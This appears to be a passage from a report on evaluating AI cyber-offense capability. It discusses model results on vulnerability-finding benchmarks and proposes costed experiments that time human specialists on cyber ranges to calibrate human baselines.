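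Evaluators could track success rates on harder tasks, and models still fail most of the challenges in some of these sets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the elite tier. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three tiers. Both models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so the tiers are at best a rough guide to difficulty for models. Human times might predict the results better, but they would have to include the time spent finding each vulnerability.

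If evaluators stopped setting human times beyond the longest task already timed, they would save the cost of human attempts but would still have to keep building harder tasks. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, whose agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

### Comparing whole ranges with their steps

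An experiment on The Last Ones could show whether summed step times are good enough. Six specialists would attempt the whole range alone and without AI, for up to 60 hours each. Other specialists would attempt single steps from prepared starting points, with three people on each step. Before anyone started, a separate panel would estimate the time for every step and for the whole range.

If the full attempts averaged 30 hours and the steps added up to 20 hours, the experiment would take 240 hours of work and cost about $48,000 at $200 an hour. AISI or another evaluator could then repeat it on Cooling Tower and two or three other ranges, ideally including one with active defenders.

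Zero Energy needs a different trial because it has no list of steps. Six specialists could each work on it for two 40-hour weeks, at a total cost of about $96,000, and log what they tried. The trial would be informative even if all six failed, because the chance of that would be less than 2% if at least half of qualified people could finish within 80 hours.

If people took between one and two times the summed step times to complete every range, evaluators could multiply their sums by the average ratio to get usable human times for attacks that last several weeks and follow a known route. If the ratio were 1.5 on one range and 6 on another, a summed time would be little better than a guess, and evaluators would have to pay for full attempts or report only that a task takes longer than any they have timed.
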